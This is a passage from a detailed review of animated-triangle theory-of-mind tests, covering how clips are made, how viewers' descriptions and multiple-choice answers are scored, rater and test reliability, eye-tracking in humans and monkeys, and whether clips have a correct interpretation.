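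Schuster and colleagues adapted the tool to record the triangles' positions 133 times a second. They gave 51 people 30 seconds to plan and 45 seconds to act out each of five words: mocking, seducing and surprising, which involve mental states, and following and fighting, which don't. Of the 255 resulting clips, the researchers rejected 53 that were too short or covered too little of the screen. Another 37 people then made their own versions and rated 40 of the remaining clips, which ranged from slow to fast for each word. They rated how well each clip showed each of the five words, from one to ten. Their accuracy was the rating for the right word minus the average rating for the other four.

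On this measure, viewers scored about 2.5 points lower on the mental-state clips. In most earlier studies, healthy adults did at least as well on theory-of-mind clips as on goal-directed ones, and the researchers suggest that hand-made sets may have hidden a real difference in difficulty. The tasks and scoring differed, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Performed clips vary much more naturally than hand-made ones, but they also reflect how the performer moves. Schuster and colleagues measured jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. Viewers recognised mental-state clips better when the movement was smooth, and fighting clips better when it was jerky. They were also slightly more accurate when a clip's jerk resembled that of their own animation of the same word. In earlier work by Edey and colleagues, autistic people had made jerkier animations than non-autistic people,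 and non-autistic viewers had trouble interpreting them. Clips performed by one group may therefore favour viewers who move like that group. Schuster and colleagues' participants were mostly young women at one university, so it's unclear whether the result holds for other people.

A designer can get more control by writing a program that moves the shapes. Someone used to have to work out by hand what a word like "hesitantly" meant in terms of speed and direction, but language models can now write this code. In the system that Liu and Chilton (2026) describe in *fog*, a verb such as "chase" becomes a function that sets a shape's main path. An adverb or emotion becomes another function that adds a limited change to that path, such as a tremor for fear. A user can combine the two so that one triangle follows another hesitantly, then change "hesitantly" to "eagerly" while keeping the same verb.

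So far, animations have been less convincing when the parts of a movement are coded separately, although this approach looks ideal for varying one cue at a time. Liu and Chilton had the model Claude Fable 5 generate animations for words and phrases, and asked online raters to score how well each animation matched its phrase from one to five. For phrases like "hesitantly chase", animations averaged 3.86 when the model could write the code however it liked, but 2.84 when it had to write the verb and the adverb as separate functions. Liu and Chilton call this a trade-off between structure and expressive range. As a compromise, they had the model write the main movement as a single function and add interchangeable layers to it.

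By default, fog stretches shapes in the direction they are moving and gives them a trail, to make them look more alive. In a test, these effects would be unwanted extra cues to animacy. Researchers could probably leave them out with little effect on quality, since animations without them got nearly the same ratings (3.50 without and 3.61 with for verbs, 3.88 without and 3.90 with for adverbs).

The system is also easy for beginners to use. Twelve people without professional animation experience each edited one scene with the full system and another with a version that accepted only written prompts. Eight said the full system gave them more control. One scene showed a group rejecting an outsider, and a participant planned to have the outsider win the group over by bringing them water. Because the group's attitude changes, this plot is much closer to a theory-of-mind script than a chase is.

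The raters, however, could see the word when they judged each clip, and a clip can match "guard" well without making a viewer who hasn't seen the word think of guarding. The 32 verbs in the evaluation included "flee", "escort" and "intercept", but none of them required one shape to change what another believes, so the ratings don't show whether generated code can produce a convincing deception.

### Turning "coaxing" into a clip

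A designer making a new coaxing clip might start with a small triangle in the corner of an enclosure with one doorway, and a large triangle outside. The large triangle approaches, and the small one comes partway out to meet it. The large one then moves too fast and drives the small one back, so the large one withdraws to give it more room. Eventually the small triangle comes out, and it stays in place when the large one approaches again more slowly.

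Without that last approach, a viewer could reasonably say that the small triangle was hiding from the large one and left when the danger had passed, an explanation that involves no persuasion.

For the control clip, the designer can keep both triangles' movements but delay every movement of the small triangle by eight seconds. Both clips last 30 seconds, and the times below are in seconds.

| Movement | Coaxing clip | Control clip |
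|---|---|---|
| Large triangle comes toward the doorway and stops | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Small triangle comes halfway to the doorway | 4–6 | 12–14 |
| Large triangle darts closer | 6–8 | 6–8 |
| Small triangle retreats to its corner | 7–9 | 15–17 |
| Large triangle backs away | 9–12 | 9–12 |
| Small triangle comes to the doorway | 13–16 | 21–24 |
| Large triangle moves a little farther off | 16–19 | 16–19 |
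| Small triangle comes just outside | 20–22 | 28–30 |
| Large triangle slowly approaches and stops | 25–27 | 25–27 |

Each triangle follows the same path at the same speed in both clips. The large one moves for 13 seconds and the small one for nine. They never touch, and their paths don't cross, so the delay can't make them collide. In each clip, they move at the same time for exactly one second. Matching this overlap matters because Schuster and colleagues found that simultaneous movement helped predict accuracy for mental-state clips but not for the others.

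The clips differ in how the triangles respond to each other. In the coaxing clip, the small triangle starts to retreat one second after the large one darts forward, and the large one backs away as soon as the retreat is over. In the control, the small triangle does not respond to the dart. It retreats seven seconds after the dart has ended, when the large triangle has already backed away and stopped.

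The match is still imperfect because the distance between the triangles changes differently over time, so the designer would have to measure it and perhaps adjust the paths. At 12 seconds in the control, the small triangle also happens to set out just as the large one stops backing away, which some viewers will probably take as a response. Piloting would show how many do, and the designer could then try a different delay or combine the large triangle's path with a small triangle's path from another clip.

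If viewers described only the first clip as coaxing, that would show they were sensitive to the timing between the triangles, but they might still be reacting to responsiveness in general, which a chase also has. To test for persuasion, the designer would need another control in which the triangles respond to each other just as promptly but neither has to win the other over, such as a game of taking turns advancing and retreating.

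## How responses become scores

A viewer who watches a coaxing clip might say, "The big one wants the little one to come outside." To compare viewers, researchers must turn such answers into numbers. In the original method for the Frith-Happé animations, a tester asks an open question about each clip, without mentioning minds or feelings, and trained raters later score the answer. Adolescents in *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* typed their answers to "what was happening in the cartoon?" In *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task*, Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues (2022) tested 1,546 Danish adolescents. Their testers said "Please tell me what happens in this animation" to anyone who had not started talking during the clip.

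### Two scores for one description

Raters usually give each description an intentionality score and an appropriateness score. The intentionality score measures how far the description uses the language of deliberate action and mental states, whether or not that language fits the clip. It has six levels, shown here with invented examples.

| Score | What the description contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
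| 0 | Action that is not deliberate | "They just float around." |
| 1 | Deliberate action that does not involve the other triangle | "The blue one is exploring." |
| 2 | Deliberate action with the other triangle | "They're dancing together." |
| 3 | Deliberate action in response to what the other does | "The blue one runs away because the red one is chasing it." |
| 4 | Deliberate action in response to the other's mental state | "The red one backs off because the blue one is scared." |
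| 5 | Deliberate action meant to affect the other's mental state | "The red one is trying to convince the blue one that it's safe." |

The appropriateness score rates how well a description matches the story the clip's makers intended, but its range varies between studies. Andersen and colleagues rate from 0 to 3 and cite Castelli's *Movement and Mind* (2000) for the scale. *Two Sides of Theory of Mind* uses the same range, where 0 means an inappropriate answer or none and 3 means an appropriate and clear one. Roux and colleagues also credit Castelli with their criteria, but their scale stops at 2. *Theory of Mind Mediates the Association Between Autistic Traits and Social Isolation* (Lo, Dale and colleagues, 2025), a study of middle-aged and older adults, also uses a maximum of 2. A total appropriateness score of 8 on four clips is therefore the maximum on the shorter scale but two-thirds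 of the maximum on the longer one. The intentionality scale varies less, although *Effectiveness of the serious game ‘You & I’ in changing mentalizing abilities* reports a version that runs only from 0 to 3.

In the Frith-Happé coaxing clip, the large red triangle tries to get the small blue one to leave an enclosure, and pushes it at one point. The table shows how a rater would probably score three invented descriptions of this clip. Appropriateness is scored out of 3.

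| Description | Intentionality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| "The mother is trying to persuade her child to go out. The child is nervous, but she talks it round." | 5 | 3 |
| "The big triangle pushes the small one until it goes outside." | 2 | 1 |
| "The small one is pretending to be ill so that the big one will feel guilty about their quarrel." | 5 | 0 |

The story about guilt describes many mental states, including a plan to create a false belief, but has nothing to do with the clip. It scores as high as the correct description on intentionality alone. The viewer who mentions only pushing gets a low intentionality score, but may have understood the clip and just reported what happened.

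Adding the scores together does not solve the problem. Lo and colleagues gave each theory-of-mind clip up to 5 points for intentionality, 2 for appropriateness and 1 for mentioning a mental state, for a maximum of 32 across four clips. A viewer who told a story like the one about guilt for every clip would get 24 points despite being wrong every time, while one who always gave answers like the pushing one would get about 12.

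A high intentionality score is not always desirable. Someone who sees a plot in a random clip is reading too much into it, so the ideal score there is low. Andersen and colleagues had earlier results for 893 of their adolescents on a puzzle about copying patterns with blocks, a rough measure of general intelligence. Those who had done better on the puzzle tended to get slightly higher intentionality scores on theory-of-mind clips (a correlation of 0.15) and slightly lower ones on random clips (−0.16). They were apparently a little better at adjusting their language to the clip.

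Roux and colleagues object that the intentionality scale combines two separate judgments, whether the triangles affect each other, which they call contingency, and whether the triangles act on purpose. "The red one bumps into the blue one and knocks it away" scores 0 because it describes an effect but no purpose. "The blue one is exploring" scores 1, since it describes a purpose but no effect on the other triangle. A description needs both to reach 3. They therefore added a second scoring system, in which raters classified each action in a viewer's description as intentional or mechanical, and as contingent or not.

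### Do the raters agree, and do the clips?

Raters can agree closely. Andersen and colleagues measured agreement on descriptions given by 246 adolescents using the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, and got values from 0.77 to 0.97 depending on the clip and scale. Lo and colleagues, whose raters had practised together on a fifth of the answers, got values from 0.80 to 0.94.

*Two Sides of Theory of Mind* reports much weaker agreement among three raters. For theory-of-mind clips, Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 for appropriateness and 0.38 for intentionality. The gap is partly due to the statistic, since kappa measures exact agreement beyond chance. It counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 0 and 5, while the intraclass correlation counts them as a smaller disagreement. Even so, raters who often differ by a point on a six-point scale will have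 trouble detecting small differences between viewers.

Researchers use Cronbach's alpha to check whether a viewer who understands coaxing also tends to understand mocking, which agreement between raters doesn't show. Alpha measures how strongly people's scores on different items are correlated. It is close to 0 if the scores are unrelated and close to 1 if every item ranks people the same way. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 0.7.

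In Andersen and colleagues' study, alpha for the four theory-of-mind clips was 0.54 for appropriateness and 0.51 for intentionality, and for the goal-directed clips it was about 0.3. Longer tests have higher alphas. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, twelve theory-of-mind clips that correlated with one another as strongly as these four would have an alpha of about 0.78 for appropriateness. Lo and colleagues report 0.88 from only four clips. Their sample of 111 adults was more varied, and nearly half were autistic, which may have spread out the scores and raised alpha.

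### Klin's Social Attribution Task

Ami Klin's Social Attribution Task, from 2000, uses Heider and Simmel's original film. According to *The Social Shapes Test as a Self-Administered, Online Measure of Social Intelligence* (Brown, Heck and Chabris, 2023), viewers answered 17 questions, each after a particular segment of the film. One question was what had happened to the big triangle.

Raters then looked for particular kinds of words, which Klin used to calculate separate indices. Words for thoughts, such as "believes", count toward a cognitive theory-of-mind index, and words for emotions, such as "frightened", count toward an affective one. Klin also measured how often viewers gave the shapes a personality, for instance by calling the large triangle a bully, and how well they identified the social meaning of the movements. The three-year-old who said that "the daddy" got mad and broke the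 house would score on the affective index but not the cognitive one, a difference that a single rating would hide.

Klin's main result was that people with autism or Asperger's disorder used fewer words for mental and emotional states than other viewers, mentioned fewer personality traits and had more difficulty identifying the social meaning of the movements. *The Social Attribution Task-Multiple Choice (SAT-MC)* (Johannesen, Lurie and colleagues, 2013) reports that low scores in Klin's clinical samples were unrelated to verbal IQ, which is evidence against explaining them by lower verbal fluency.

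When later researchers gave people the task twice, each person's scores were only modestly consistent. Altschuler and Faja found that the affective index was slightly less stable than the cognitive one. Counting words has the same weakness as the intentionality score, because viewers can use many mental-state words and still misunderstand the film.

### Replacing the description with a list of answers

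Transcribing and rating descriptions takes a long time, and the scores depend partly on how well viewers express themselves. In 2011, Sarah White and colleagues published a multiple-choice version of the Frith-Happé test. After each of the twelve clips, viewers decide whether it showed no interaction, a physical interaction or a mental one, which White and colleagues defined as involving "the manipulation of the emotions and thoughts of one triangle by the other". Viewers who correctly classify a theory-of-mind clip then choose, from five options, how each triangle feels at the end. Viewers can score up to 12 points for classifying the clips and 8 for naming the feelings. Someone who guessed every answer would average 4 points for classifying and about 0.5 for feelings, because they would reach only a third of the feelings questions.

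White and colleagues compared 16 autistic adults with 15 non-autistic adults, and both the multiple-choice scores and the ratings of descriptions differed between the groups. Few researchers adopted the multiple-choice version at first. In *Further developing the Frith–Happé animations*, Livingston, Shah and colleagues (2021) put it online and gave it to 285 people from the general population. They then compared online and laboratory results in a sample of 339, and replicated White's group difference in a sample of 231 autistic and non-autistic adults. According to Andersen and colleagues, the correlations between multiple-choice scores and ratings of descriptions in the sample of 285 ranged from 0.26 to 0.48, which Livingston and colleagues took as evidence that the quicker test was valid.

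Klin also wrote multiple-choice questions for the Social Attribution Task. In the resulting test, the SAT-MC, viewers watch a 64-second version of the film twice, then watch short segments of it and answer 19 questions. One of the four answers to each question describes the action with the correct emotional intent, two give it a wrong intent, and one describes only the motion of the shapes. A viewer who keeps choosing the motion answers apparently doesn't see minds in the film, or prefers not to mention them, while one who keeps choosing the wrong intents sees minds but misjudges what they intend. These two viewers can get the same total score, because all wrong answers are scored the same. Researchers could tell them apart by counting the two kinds of error separately.

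Johannesen and colleagues made an alternate form of the SAT-MC, with similar shapes and the same timing but a new plot, so that they could test people before and after a treatment without showing them the same film twice. They gave each of 92 university students one of the two forms. The average score was about 16 out of 19 on both forms, and five students in each group answered every question correctly.

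Brown and colleagues' Social Shapes Test has 23 short videos with one multiple-choice question each. The videos are the kind that Ratajska, Brown and Chabris made, with plots that include bullying, comforting and deceiving. People take the test online without a tester and can replay each video as often as they like, so remembering the plot matters less than in the SAT-MC. The instructions tell them that the shapes "can be interpreted as people interacting with each other", so the test doesn't measure whether someone would see the shapes that way unprompted.

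The table compares results from these tests. The row for the Social Shapes Test covers adults without a known autism diagnosis.

| Test | Viewers | Average score | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Frith-Happé clips | 1,546 adolescents (Andersen and colleagues) | 10.1 of 12 | 0.21 to 0.36, depending on the kind of clip |
| Classifying Frith-Happé clips | 387 adults online (Brown and colleagues) | about 7 of 12 | 0.09 to 0.64, depending on the kind of clip |
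| Naming the triangles' feelings | the same 387 adults | 5.8 of 8 | 0.61 |
| SAT-MC | students (Johannesen and colleagues) | about 16 of 19 | 0.56 |
| SAT-MC, alternate form | students (Johannesen and colleagues) | about 16 of 19 | 0.81 |
| Social Shapes Test | 829 adults (Brown and colleagues) | 15.9 of 23 | 0.67 |

Several of these tests have a ceiling effect, with many viewers scoring so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish good performance from very good. Andersen and colleagues concluded that classifying the clips was too easy for adolescents in the general population. Scores on the Social Shapes Test are less clustered near the maximum. Its internal consistency is modest, but when Brown and colleagues gave 387 adults two shortened forms about a week apart, scores on the two forms correlated at 0.61.

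### Correlations with other tests

If a test measures theory of mind, people who do well on it should also do well on other tests of theory of mind, and their scores should depend less on unrelated abilities such as vocabulary or puzzle-solving. Scores on both forms of the SAT-MC correlated with scores on a test of recognising emotions in video clips of an actor. Neither form correlated significantly with a test of finding the missing part of a picture, or with self-reported college entrance exam scores. But with only 92 students divided between the two forms, a modest correlation could easily have gone undetected. In an earlier study of people with schizophrenia, SAT-MC scores were unrelated to verbal learning and processing speed, but they correlated with executive function (the ability to plan and control one's thinking) about as strongly as they did with other social tests.

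Johannesen and colleagues also asked the students how many organised activities they took part in on campus, and found no relation to scores on either form of the test. This is weak evidence against the test, because people avoid such activities for many reasons.

Scores on the Social Shapes Test correlated at 0.47 with a test of reading mental states from photographs of eyes, and at 0.48 with a test of understanding emotions in written scenarios. Among the 387 adults who took the shortened forms, scores correlated at 0.44 to 0.48 with naming feelings in the Frith-Happé clips and at 0.36 to 0.42 with classifying those clips. But they correlated about as strongly with a short test of general cognitive ability, at 0.43 to 0.47.

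Much of what these tests have in common could therefore be general ability. Brown and colleagues checked this by first predicting people's feelings scores from their general ability, then adding their Social Shapes scores. Adding these explained a further 14 per cent of the variation, so the two triangle tests share something besides general ability. It may be an understanding of social motives, or just skill at answering multiple-choice questions about moving shapes. Both tests also helped predict knowledge of social norms, which Brown and colleagues measured without shapes, and this gives some support to the first explanation.

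### What changes when viewers choose an answer

Andersen and colleagues had the same adolescents describe each clip and then classify it. To compare the two methods, they treated an intentionality score of 4 or 5 as equivalent to choosing "mental interaction".

Between 73 and 97 per cent of the adolescents classified each theory-of-mind clip correctly, but only 33 to 60 per cent gave a description that scored 4 or 5. The gap was widest for one clip, which 97 per cent classified as mental but only 33 per cent described that way. Adolescents whose descriptions scored below 4 were just as likely as the others to choose the right category, so for this clip a correct choice is almost no evidence that the viewer had mentioned a mental state a moment earlier.

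The descriptions were also not fully spontaneous, because the adolescents had written definitions of the three categories throughout the test and had already practised on three clips with feedback. They knew that some clips were about thoughts and emotions, but still often left these out of their descriptions. A person who says "he gets her to come out" may take the persuasion for granted, as people do when they talk about their friends.

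Choosing from a list is easier in some ways than describing a clip, because viewers don't have to find the word "persuade" and can eliminate unlikely answers or guess. Viewers can also see from the list that a mental interpretation is possible, which someone with a weak tendency to mentalize may not have considered. But a correct choice can hide a misunderstanding that a description can reveal. Viewers who wrongly think the small triangle is pretending to be ill will still correctly choose "mental interaction". They are less likely to answer the feelings questions correctly, because each plot has its own answers.

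In Andersen and colleagues' sample, the correlation between classifying theory-of-mind clips and the intentionality of the descriptions was only 0.20. Random error explains part of why it was so low. Even if the two methods measured exactly the same ability, alphas of 0.36 and 0.51 would limit the expected correlation to about 0.43, the square root of their product. The observed correlation is about half that, so the methods probably measure partly different things. Livingston and colleagues' higher correlations also suggest this, since even 0.48 is too low for the methods to be interchangeable.

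Multiple choice also makes some of the difficulty depend on the wording of the answers rather than on the clip. Brown and colleagues' two short forms had the same 14 videos but different questions, and people averaged 9.5 correct answers on one and 10.9 on the other.

The wording may also explain why results for the Frith-Happé clips differ so much. Most of the Danish adolescents classified every theory-of-mind clip correctly, but 85 per cent of Brown and colleagues' online participants called the coaxing clip a physical interaction, and most of them thought chasing was mental. Their answers to the four theory-of-mind clips were almost unrelated (alpha = 0.09). The adolescents had a tester, simplified definitions and feedback on practice clips, any of which could have taught them what the researchers meant by "mental". Without such help, "physical" is a reasonable answer for a clip in which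 one triangle pushes another.

The same adults did better at naming the triangles' feelings, and these scores, unlike their classification scores, helped predict their knowledge of social norms and their judgments about how to handle everyday social situations. If a researcher can use only one part of the multiple-choice test, the feelings questions look like the better choice, at least for adults tested online.

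### Measuring where viewers look

Infants and animals can't describe a clip or choose from written answers, so researchers have also tried to detect mentalizing from eye movements. Adults' fixations, the periods when the eyes rest on one place, tend to be longest during theory-of-mind clips. Klein and colleagues found that clips with longer fixations also tended to get descriptions with higher intentionality scores. *Windows to the Social Mind* describes a replication with 12 adults, who looked mostly at the blue triangle but divided their attention more evenly between the two triangles as intentionality increased.

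Rhesus monkeys do not show the human pattern. In an experiment with six monkeys, fixations lasted no longer during theory-of-mind clips than during random ones. As a group, the monkeys fixated longest during goal-directed clips, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the amount of movement on the screen. The monkeys watched the clips only about 30 per cent of the time.

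Dureux and colleagues showed theory-of-mind, goal-directed and random clips to eleven marmosets and eleven humans. The marmosets' average fixation lasted between 220 and 236 milliseconds for every kind of clip, but the proportion of time they spent looking at the large red triangle was 13 percentage points higher during theory-of-mind clips than during either of the other kinds. In humans, the increase was 23 points over goal-directed clips and 31 points over random ones.

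In brain scans of six marmosets, theory-of-mind clips produced more activity than random clips in a wide network, including temporal and parietal areas similar to those that respond in humans. Visual and motor areas also responded more. A comparable study of macaques had found no difference between the two kinds of clip. As in the human scans, the only control was random clips, so the extra activity may not be specific to mentalizing. Dureux and colleagues caution that the results don't mean marmosets attribute mental states as humans do.

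Looking time alone can't show that a viewer attributes a mental state, because people and animals look longer at things for many reasons. A slow-moving triangle is easier to follow, and a confusing scene may take longer to understand. The triangles also move differently in each kind of clip, so a viewer who responds only to movement could still produce a different gaze pattern for each kind. The correlation with human descriptions doesn't rule this out, since the same differences in movement could affect both what people say and how long they look.

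A fixation also doesn't show what the viewer is thinking. Two people may look at the red triangle for the same length of time, one because it seems to be coaxing the other triangle and one because it seems to be threatening it. Their eye movements might be the same even though they would describe the animation differently.

For the same reasons, the results from rhesus monkeys are not good evidence that they never attribute mental states. Human mocking and seducing may mean nothing to a monkey, and the monkeys may have found triangles boring.

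The same uncertainty affects research on people. Roux and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia described the animations poorly, although their eye movements suggested "preserved implicit mentalizing", in the words of the study's title. They may attribute mental states to the triangles but have difficulty putting them into words. However, the triangles' movement alone could explain why gaze differed between theory-of-mind and goal-directed clips, so normal eye movements may show only that these viewers followed the triangles normally.

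## Whether a clip has a correct interpretation

Marking a viewer's answer right or wrong assumes that the clip has a correct interpretation. If someone says that a man left a party because he was bored, the man's state of mind makes the statement true or false. Triangles have no minds, so no fact about the large triangle can make it true that it is coaxing the small one. Maxi, the boy in a false-belief story, is fictional and has no mind either, but the experimenter tells children what he has and hasn't seen, while viewers of a silent clip get no such information.

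Because the triangles have no thoughts, researchers need something else to compare viewers' answers with. They can use what the clip's maker meant to show, what most viewers see, or, if software agents produced the movement, the goals a programmer gave those agents.

### Three standards

Most researchers count an answer as correct if it matches the script or word that the clip's maker tried to depict. The appropriateness score measures this match. *Increased Functional Connectivity Involving the Parahippocampal Gyrus in Patients with Schizophrenia*, for example, calls "mental interaction" the "correct option" for every theory-of-mind clip. AI research has adopted the same standard. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), the judge scoring a model's description sees the clip's category and script.

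By the maker's standard, a clip's correct interpretation is the one its animator intended, so it exists before anyone watches the clip. But if an animator tries and fails to show mocking, and every viewer sees a dance, every viewer is wrong by this standard.

By the majority's standard, an answer is correct if most viewers give it. Most of Brown and colleagues' online participants called the coaxing clip a physical interaction, which was right by this standard but wrong by the maker's. *Characterising the spatial and oscillatory unfolding of Theory of Mind in adults* had 20 adults describe 28 clips, of which 16 were supposed to show social interactions and 12 random movement. Their descriptions showed a consensus on only six clips of each kind, so the other 16 clips had a correct answer only by the maker's standard. The majority's standard also makes an unusual answer wrong even if the viewer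 noticed something that everyone else missed.

The third standard is available only for simulated clips. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated such clips in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* by giving software agents goals and using a program to compute their movements. An agent's goal might be to push an object into a particular corner, and a viewer who names that goal is correct.

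But the programmed goal may not be visible. Ying and colleagues point out that when one agent blocks another, it is often unclear where the blocked agent was trying to go. Suppose an agent is heading for the far corner, but the other agent stops it as it passes the near one. Most viewers might say it wanted to reach the near corner. That answer would be counted as correct if judged against the majority's answer but wrong if judged against the programmed goal, even though it was a sensible conclusion from what was on the screen.

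### A thousand viewers and ten clips

Varrier and Finn (2022), in *Seeing Social*, compared makers' labels with viewers' reports. They used data from the Human Connectome Project, a brain-mapping study in which 1,049 healthy adults watched ten 20-second clips in a scanner. The project's researchers had labelled five clips as mental and five as random. After each clip, viewers pressed a button to report that the interaction was mental, that it was random, or that they weren't sure.

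Viewers agreed almost completely about some clips. Among viewers who were sure, 886 saw a social interaction in the coaxing clip and six did not. In a clip where the triangles move like billiard balls, 16 saw a social interaction and 876 did not. Viewers were more divided about Random Mechanical, a clip of four circles, a triangle and a long rectangle. Its label was "random", but 107 people saw a social interaction in it and 670 did not.

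Another ambiguous clip, Fishing, shows a circle with a fishing pole and an oblong fish. The project's researchers classified it as a "mental interaction". A viewer could understand the clip and still doubt that the term applies to an angler and a fish, so some of the disagreement may be about the term rather than what happens on the screen.

Varrier and Finn's results are less of a problem for the Frith-Happé set than The Transmitter's *People’s perceptions of ‘social’ animations don’t always square with researchers’ labels* suggests. The article describes all ten clips as Frith-Happé animations, but the three that Varrier and Finn single out as ambiguous all use shapes other than the red and blue triangles.

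Even the near-unanimous answers show very little about how people understood the plot. Varrier and Finn also ran an online experiment in which 100 people pressed a key as soon as they had decided whether a clip was social. The median decision time for the coaxing clip was 3.45 seconds, so most people had evidently decided before they could have followed much of the coaxing. Viewers who pressed "social" may have agreed only that the triangles were interacting, while having different stories in mind.

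In the scans, brain activity followed viewers' own impressions more closely than the makers' labels. Varrier and Finn divided the brain into 268 regions and tested whether the viewer's answer or the label better explained the activity in each region during the clips. The viewer's answer did clearly better in 44 regions and the label in 11. Neither had a clear advantage in the other 213, which is unsurprising because answers and labels usually matched.

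Viewers of Random Mechanical all saw the same movements but interpreted them differently. Those who saw a social interaction had more activity in many brain regions than those who did not. Seventy regions showed this difference both for Random Mechanical and in two other comparisons, one between the coaxing and billiard clips and one across all ten clips. In 35 of these regions, activity across the ten clips was intermediate when viewers were unsure.

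These results are good evidence that people who disagreed with a label had usually seen the clip differently rather than just pressed the wrong button, but they don't show that those people were right. Someone who mistakes a coat on a door for a burglar presumably has the brain activity of a person who sees a burglar. Emily Finn nevertheless draws a broad conclusion, asking The Transmitter "who is to say what is correct or incorrect with these animations?" Francesca Happé, who helped create the triangle clips, told the same outlet that the data confirmed earlier findings of "rich mental state attribution", but viewers responded by choosing among three buttons, which can't show how rich their interpretations were.

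Researchers who treat the labels as correct may discard people who simply interpreted the clips differently. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind*, which uses the same project's data, excluded 56 people who reported a social interaction in fewer than 62 per cent of the social clips. There were five such clips, so disagreeing with the labels on two was enough to be excluded. Some of these people were probably not paying attention, but others may have watched carefully and seen no interaction.

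### Twenty-seven clips and twenty-seven verbs

Agreement is much lower when viewers have to say what kind of interaction they saw. *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes* (Yun and Lu, 2025) used 27 clips from the Charade dataset of acted-out verbs, the best available clip for each verb. The clips lasted two to six seconds, and 114 students could replay each one as often as they liked before choosing which of the 27 verbs described it best.

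Viewers gave a wide spread of answers for most clips. If they had recovered the performers' words, nearly everyone would have chosen "hug" for the hugging clip and "herd" for the herding clip. Viewers chose some labels, including "follow", "bother", "avoid", "encircle" and "kiss", much more often than the roughly 4 per cent expected by chance.

The scatter exaggerates viewers' disagreement because many labels overlap. A triangle that follows another may also be accompanying it, and "hug", "huddle" and "kiss" all bring two triangles close together. A viewer who picks "accompany" when the performer meant "follow" has hardly misunderstood the clip, but a test that accepts only the performer's word scores that answer the same as "fight".

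In a second study, Yun and Lu avoided labels. They showed 70 other students three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Two clips counted as similar if people seldom picked either one when both were on the screen. The researchers then tried to predict these similarities from measurements of the movement, from the performers' words, and from descriptions by a separate group of 39 people. They used language software to estimate how close the words were in meaning.

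| Basis for predicting which clips look alike | Correlation with viewers' judgments |
|---|---|
| The word the performer acted out | 0.14 |
| Speed, distance and other features of the movement | 0.34 |
| Viewers' full descriptions | 0.35 |
| Only the verbs in viewers' descriptions | 0.41 |
| Agreement between two halves of the viewers | 0.81 |

The last row is roughly the best any prediction could do. The performers' words predicted how viewers sorted the clips least well, and they added nothing significant once Yun and Lu accounted for viewers' own words. This comparison somewhat favours the viewers, since each clip had one word from its performer but descriptions from 39 viewers, and the researchers used different software for the two. Even so, a correlation of 0.14 is very low for words that are supposed to be the correct answers.

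The movement features and the viewers' words also explained partly different aspects of how viewers sorted the clips, so viewers apparently considered both how the triangles moved and what they seemed to be doing.

Yun and Lu also gave the labelling task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its answers also differed from the performers' words, but it used a narrower range of labels than the students, most often "follow", "avoid" and "hug". Yun and Lu call this a more biased pattern.

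The comparison has several problems. GPT-4o received still frames from each clip instead of video, and at the higher of two sampling rates, six clips exceeded its input limit. The prompt in the paper's appendix lists 31 options, including "chase" and "mimic", although according to the main text the model chose from the same 27 as the students. One model's answers are likely to be less varied than the pooled answers of 114 people, each of whom may have had a few favourite labels, so a comparison with individual students would be fairer.

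### Who made the clip

If the correct interpretation of a clip is the one its maker intended, a viewer's score could depend on whether the viewer would have expressed that intention in the same way. A non-autistic graphic artist designed the standard Frith-Happé clips. In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) investigated whether non-autistic people would do equally well on clips made by autistic people.

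In one study, autistic and non-autistic adults acted out the four theory-of-mind words from the standard set by using magnets to move two cardboard triangles around a table while a camera filmed from above. Several months later, 22 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults watched 48 of the clips, half made by each group, and nobody saw their own. They rated from 1 to 50 how well each clip showed each of the four words, and their accuracy depended on how far they rated the maker's word above the others.

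Non-autistic viewers were more accurate on clips made by non-autistic people than on clips made by autistic people, while autistic viewers did about equally well on both. The makers had explained their plans aloud before moving the triangles, and in a follow-up, other non-autistic people understood both groups' explanations equally well. This suggests that the difficulty was in the movements rather than the ideas behind them. The autistic makers' movements were jerkier, although their average speed was similar.

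The result only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the maker affected accuracy equally in both groups of viewers, a difference at least this large would still appear nearly 5 per cent of the time. Viewers also found all the clips hard. Even for clips by non-autistic makers, the correct word was only about seven points ahead of the others on average, out of a possible 49.

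*A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country. Participants used a touchscreen to act out three words that involve mental states (arguing, surprising and teasing) and three plain actions (following, searching and dancing). A few months later, they rated 144 clips by autistic and non-autistic people from both countries. This time they rated all six words for each clip, on a scale from 0 to 100.

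Non-autistic British viewers again did worse on clips made by autistic people from their own country. For the mental-state clips alone, the estimated loss was about seven points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a loss of nearly 16 points to a gain of about one, so the result was only a trend. The evidence was firmer when the researchers also included the action clips. The estimated loss on mental-state clips was then 8.6 points, with an interval that excluded zero, and the loss on action clips was not clearly different.

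The effect also appeared for following, searching and dancing, so it may not be specific to understanding minds. A meta-analysis of autism research likewise found group differences on goal-directed clips. Viewers may find some ways of moving a triangle harder to interpret, whatever word the movement is meant to convey.

British autistic viewers did about equally well on clips by both groups, as in the earlier experiment. They scored an estimated four points lower on mental-state clips by autistic makers, which could easily be due to chance. But the analysis found no clear difference between this drop and the seven-point drop among non-autistic viewers. The British clips by autistic makers could therefore have been slightly harder for everyone. If so, a mismatch between maker and viewer would not be needed to explain the result.

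The Japanese sample did not show the British pattern. Non-autistic Japanese viewers scored almost the same on mental-state clips by autistic and non-autistic Japanese makers, with an estimated difference of 0.2 points. But the interval around this estimate runs from nearly −9 to 9 points, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the British one.

The groups were also imperfectly matched. In Britain, the autistic participants were about seven years older on average than the non-autistic ones, and in Japan, they had a lower average IQ. The researchers recruited autistic people from clinics in Japan but through mailing lists and social media in Britain. Further analyses suggested that age had not affected the main results.

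### How much similarity to the maker matters

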